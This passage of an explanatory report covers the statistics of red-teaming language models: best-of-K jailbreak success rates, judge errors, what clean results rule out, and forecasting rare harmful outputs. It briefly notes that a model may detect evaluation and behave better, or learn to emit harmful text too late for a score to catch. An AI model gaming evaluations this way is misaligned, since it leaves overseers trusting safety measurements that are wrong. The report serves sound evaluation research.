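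Evaluators can at least compare systems at the same K, and they don't have to rerun the test for every value. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses an unbiased formula for this. If c of n answers to a prompt succeeded, the estimated best-of-k rate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n include at least one success. If 2 of 100 answers succeeded, the best-of-10 rate is 19%.

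### Judges that err a little

Two systems with the same true success rate can also get different scores from the same judge. If the true rate is a, the judge recognises a share t of real successes, and it wrongly flags a share f of other answers, then

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge correctly classifies about 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Those rates arise if the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of other answers from the first system, and 90% and 30% from the second. They also cite two judges that ranked the same models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

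Even if a judge rarely makes a mistake on a single answer, it is likely to make at least one when it sees many. Suppose a model never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If these errors are independent, the judge will flag at least one of 392 answers for 98% of prompts. A model that really fails 1% of the time would have the same best-of-392 rate if its answers were judged correctly, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether a model is safe or flawed.

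The problem is worst when the same judge picks the best answer and then decides whether it succeeded, because if the judge wrongly counts even one of the K answers as a success, it will pick that one. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proves a general version for reward models, in which, if the number of good answers stays the same, drawing more answers can only increase the chance of a false acceptance. If someone else picked the answer, and their mistakes were unrelated to the judge's, the judge would see only one answer per prompt, and its error rate for a safe model would stay at 1%.

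Huang's team used a separate model to pick the answer. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared this with letting the judge pick, the separate picker lowered the measured success rate only modestly. The modest drop could mean that most of the successes were real, or that the picker and the judge shared mistakes, since Huang's team had trained both in the same way, on different data from the same source.

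The prompts that take the most attempts to succeed deserve the most suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows this for programs that check mathematics solutions. Suppose a checker passes every correct solution and 0.5% of wrong ones. If one solution in ten passes, about 5% of the passes are false. If only one in a hundred passes, about half are false. In both cases, false passes make up about 0.5% of all solutions, but correct solutions are much rarer in the second.

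*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human ratings to measure automated judges' errors. One automated judge flagged answers from four models as harmful, and people then rated each flagged answer. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) were harmful, although its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. Four other judges then rated a balanced sample of 2,746 of these answers and were right only slightly more than half the time. They would do better in ordinary use, because the sample left out all the plain refusals that the first judge had recognised. But best-of-K rates count the flagged answers, so accuracy on those matters most. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so their agreement did not guarantee accuracy.

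Researchers comparing attack methods multiplied each method's measured success rate by the share of its flagged answers that were truly harmful. The method with the highest measured rate had the lowest corrected rate. This correction is too severe when the judge flags several answers to the same prompt, because only one of them has to be truly harmful for the attack to succeed. If 22% of flagged answers are truly harmful and the judge's errors are independent, ten flagged answers include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per prompt. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports a human check of 400 flagged answers, in which false positives often affected repeated sampling less than single answers because most successful runs contained several harmful answers.

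When real successes are common, a few false ones counted by the judge hardly change a best-of-K rate, but for a very safe model they can make up nearly all of it. Researchers who compare systems should measure the judge's errors separately for each system. If they compare many systems, they also need the corrections described earlier for ranking several models on one test.

### What a clean result rules out

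A red team that finds no failures has not shown that there are none, but it has ruled out high failure rates. If each test fails with probability p and the tests are independent, n tests all come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

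p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. For 520 prompts without a failure, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174 uses.

Bandana Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model fails at a rate p or has improved to half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

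likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds.

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

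A clean result on the same 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of one in a hundred, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in ten thousand. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. Kaur calculates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 independent tests, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Developers need another kind of evidence for failures rarer than that.

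Kaur's formula also shows how little we can learn about the overall rate from a single failure. At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, and at 0.5% between two and three. One failure in 520 therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven. It still proves that the flaw exists, and the flaw still needs fixing.

All of this assumes the tests are independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the rule-of-three limit rises from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

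Reports do not always make clear what the tests were. Anthropic's document for Claude 2, an early model, reports a harmful response in 4 of 328 cases, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figures give a rate per prompt, somewhere between 0.33% and 3.09%. The document does not include enough information to work out the rate per response, which is what a user would experience.

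The test prompts also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match real attacks.

### Why a high success rate can be poor evidence

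These calculations apply to a fixed list of prompts, but a skilled red team adapts. One failed attempt by such a team can be stronger evidence of safety than thousands of fixed prompts that elicit no failure. Kaur treats a whole campaign as one test and compares the chance q₁ that it produces a failure if the model is unsafe with the chance q₀ that it produces one if the model's risk is acceptable. A campaign that finds no failures multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

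If a red team's campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean campaign, in which the model isn't broken, divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a failure rate of 0.1%. If a second team's campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5, and five clean campaigns are weaker evidence than one by the first team. Both teams could advertise the same 90% success rate against unsafe models. A campaign that breaks nearly every model is still useful for finding flaws to fix, but it provides little evidence about which model is safer.

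These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate q₁, the red team must try its methods on a model known to have the flaw, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports doing this. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. A hundred prompts within one campaign are not a hundred independent tests, since each prompt depends on the answers to the previous one. If the model detects that it is under evaluation and behaves better, the true q₁ is lower than the estimate and the clean result is weaker evidence.

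### A billion uses

A red team succeeds if it finds one failure, while a developer may need the system to avoid a failure in every use. Suppose a developer wants the chance of even one catastrophic failure in a billion independent uses to be below 1%. If each use fails with probability p, this requires

1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000,000 < 0.01

which gives a p of about 10⁻¹¹, or one failure in 100 billion uses. By the rule of three, the developer would need 3/10⁻¹¹ clean tests to confirm this rate with 95% confidence, or about 300 billion. That is 300 times as many tests as there will be uses, and the ratio is the same for a deployment of any size. Even a developer who would accept a 50% chance of failure would need more than four clean tests for every use.

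Clean tests alone therefore cannot support a claim of this kind, and researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures with fewer trials. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers ordinary sampling infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. One alternative is importance sampling, in which testers use failure-prone inputs more often than users would, then weight the results to correct for this. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead monitor answers as the model writes them and, at intervals, shift sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure, based on signals inside the model. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling.

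### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Another approach is to measure how close a model comes to failing in a small test and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query will produce a harmful answer. Even if a thousand queries all get safe answers, their elicitation probabilities may range from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and the highest ones help predict what a larger set of queries would produce.

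The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set, by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular answer directly.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that for many distributions these points will lie close to a straight line.
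4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment and convert the score back to a probability.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
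|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries and sampled one answer to each would probably see no failures. But the forecast is that a deployment with a million queries will include one whose answers fail about one time in fifteen. Even without such a query, the total risk can be high, because many small probabilities add up.

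Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for harmful information, with up to 100,000 generated queries per topic and four models from Anthropic. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

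The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and looked for a keyword. When no test query failed more than half the time but some later query did, the forecast correctly predicted that one would in 75% of cases.

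They name several limits. The forecast uses only ten scores, so it depends on which queries happened to be in the test set. The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would take six. The forecasts also hold only if the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and users don't adapt to what works.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when these conditions fail. If the points follow a curve, the forecast can be too high or too low. A more serious problem arises when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the common prompts, and the forecast is too low. Fitting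 the line differently can't solve this if the scores of common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. That forecast extrapolated by less than a factor of ten, so the shape of the data can matter more than how far the forecast extrapolates.

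*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more reliable forecasts, but its test was easier because the simulated deployment contained almost no new queries. The researchers took 309 harmful queries with 25 paraphrases of each and randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to the test set and 70% to the simulated deployment. With that many paraphrases, nearly every query would have had some in both sets.

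Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its highest scores do follow the line, instead of changing the forecasting method. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and about 60, and lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that, as is usual when training against a test, the model may only learn to produce the harmful text too late in its reply for the score to detect. In one experiment they checked for this by sampling longer replies, and none of the trained models' replies leaked the secret they were supposed to protect.

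Users who adapt remain a problem for every forecast of this kind. If someone publishes a prompt that one user in a hundred million would have written by chance, it can become common within a day, and the failure rate then rises even though the model has not changed.
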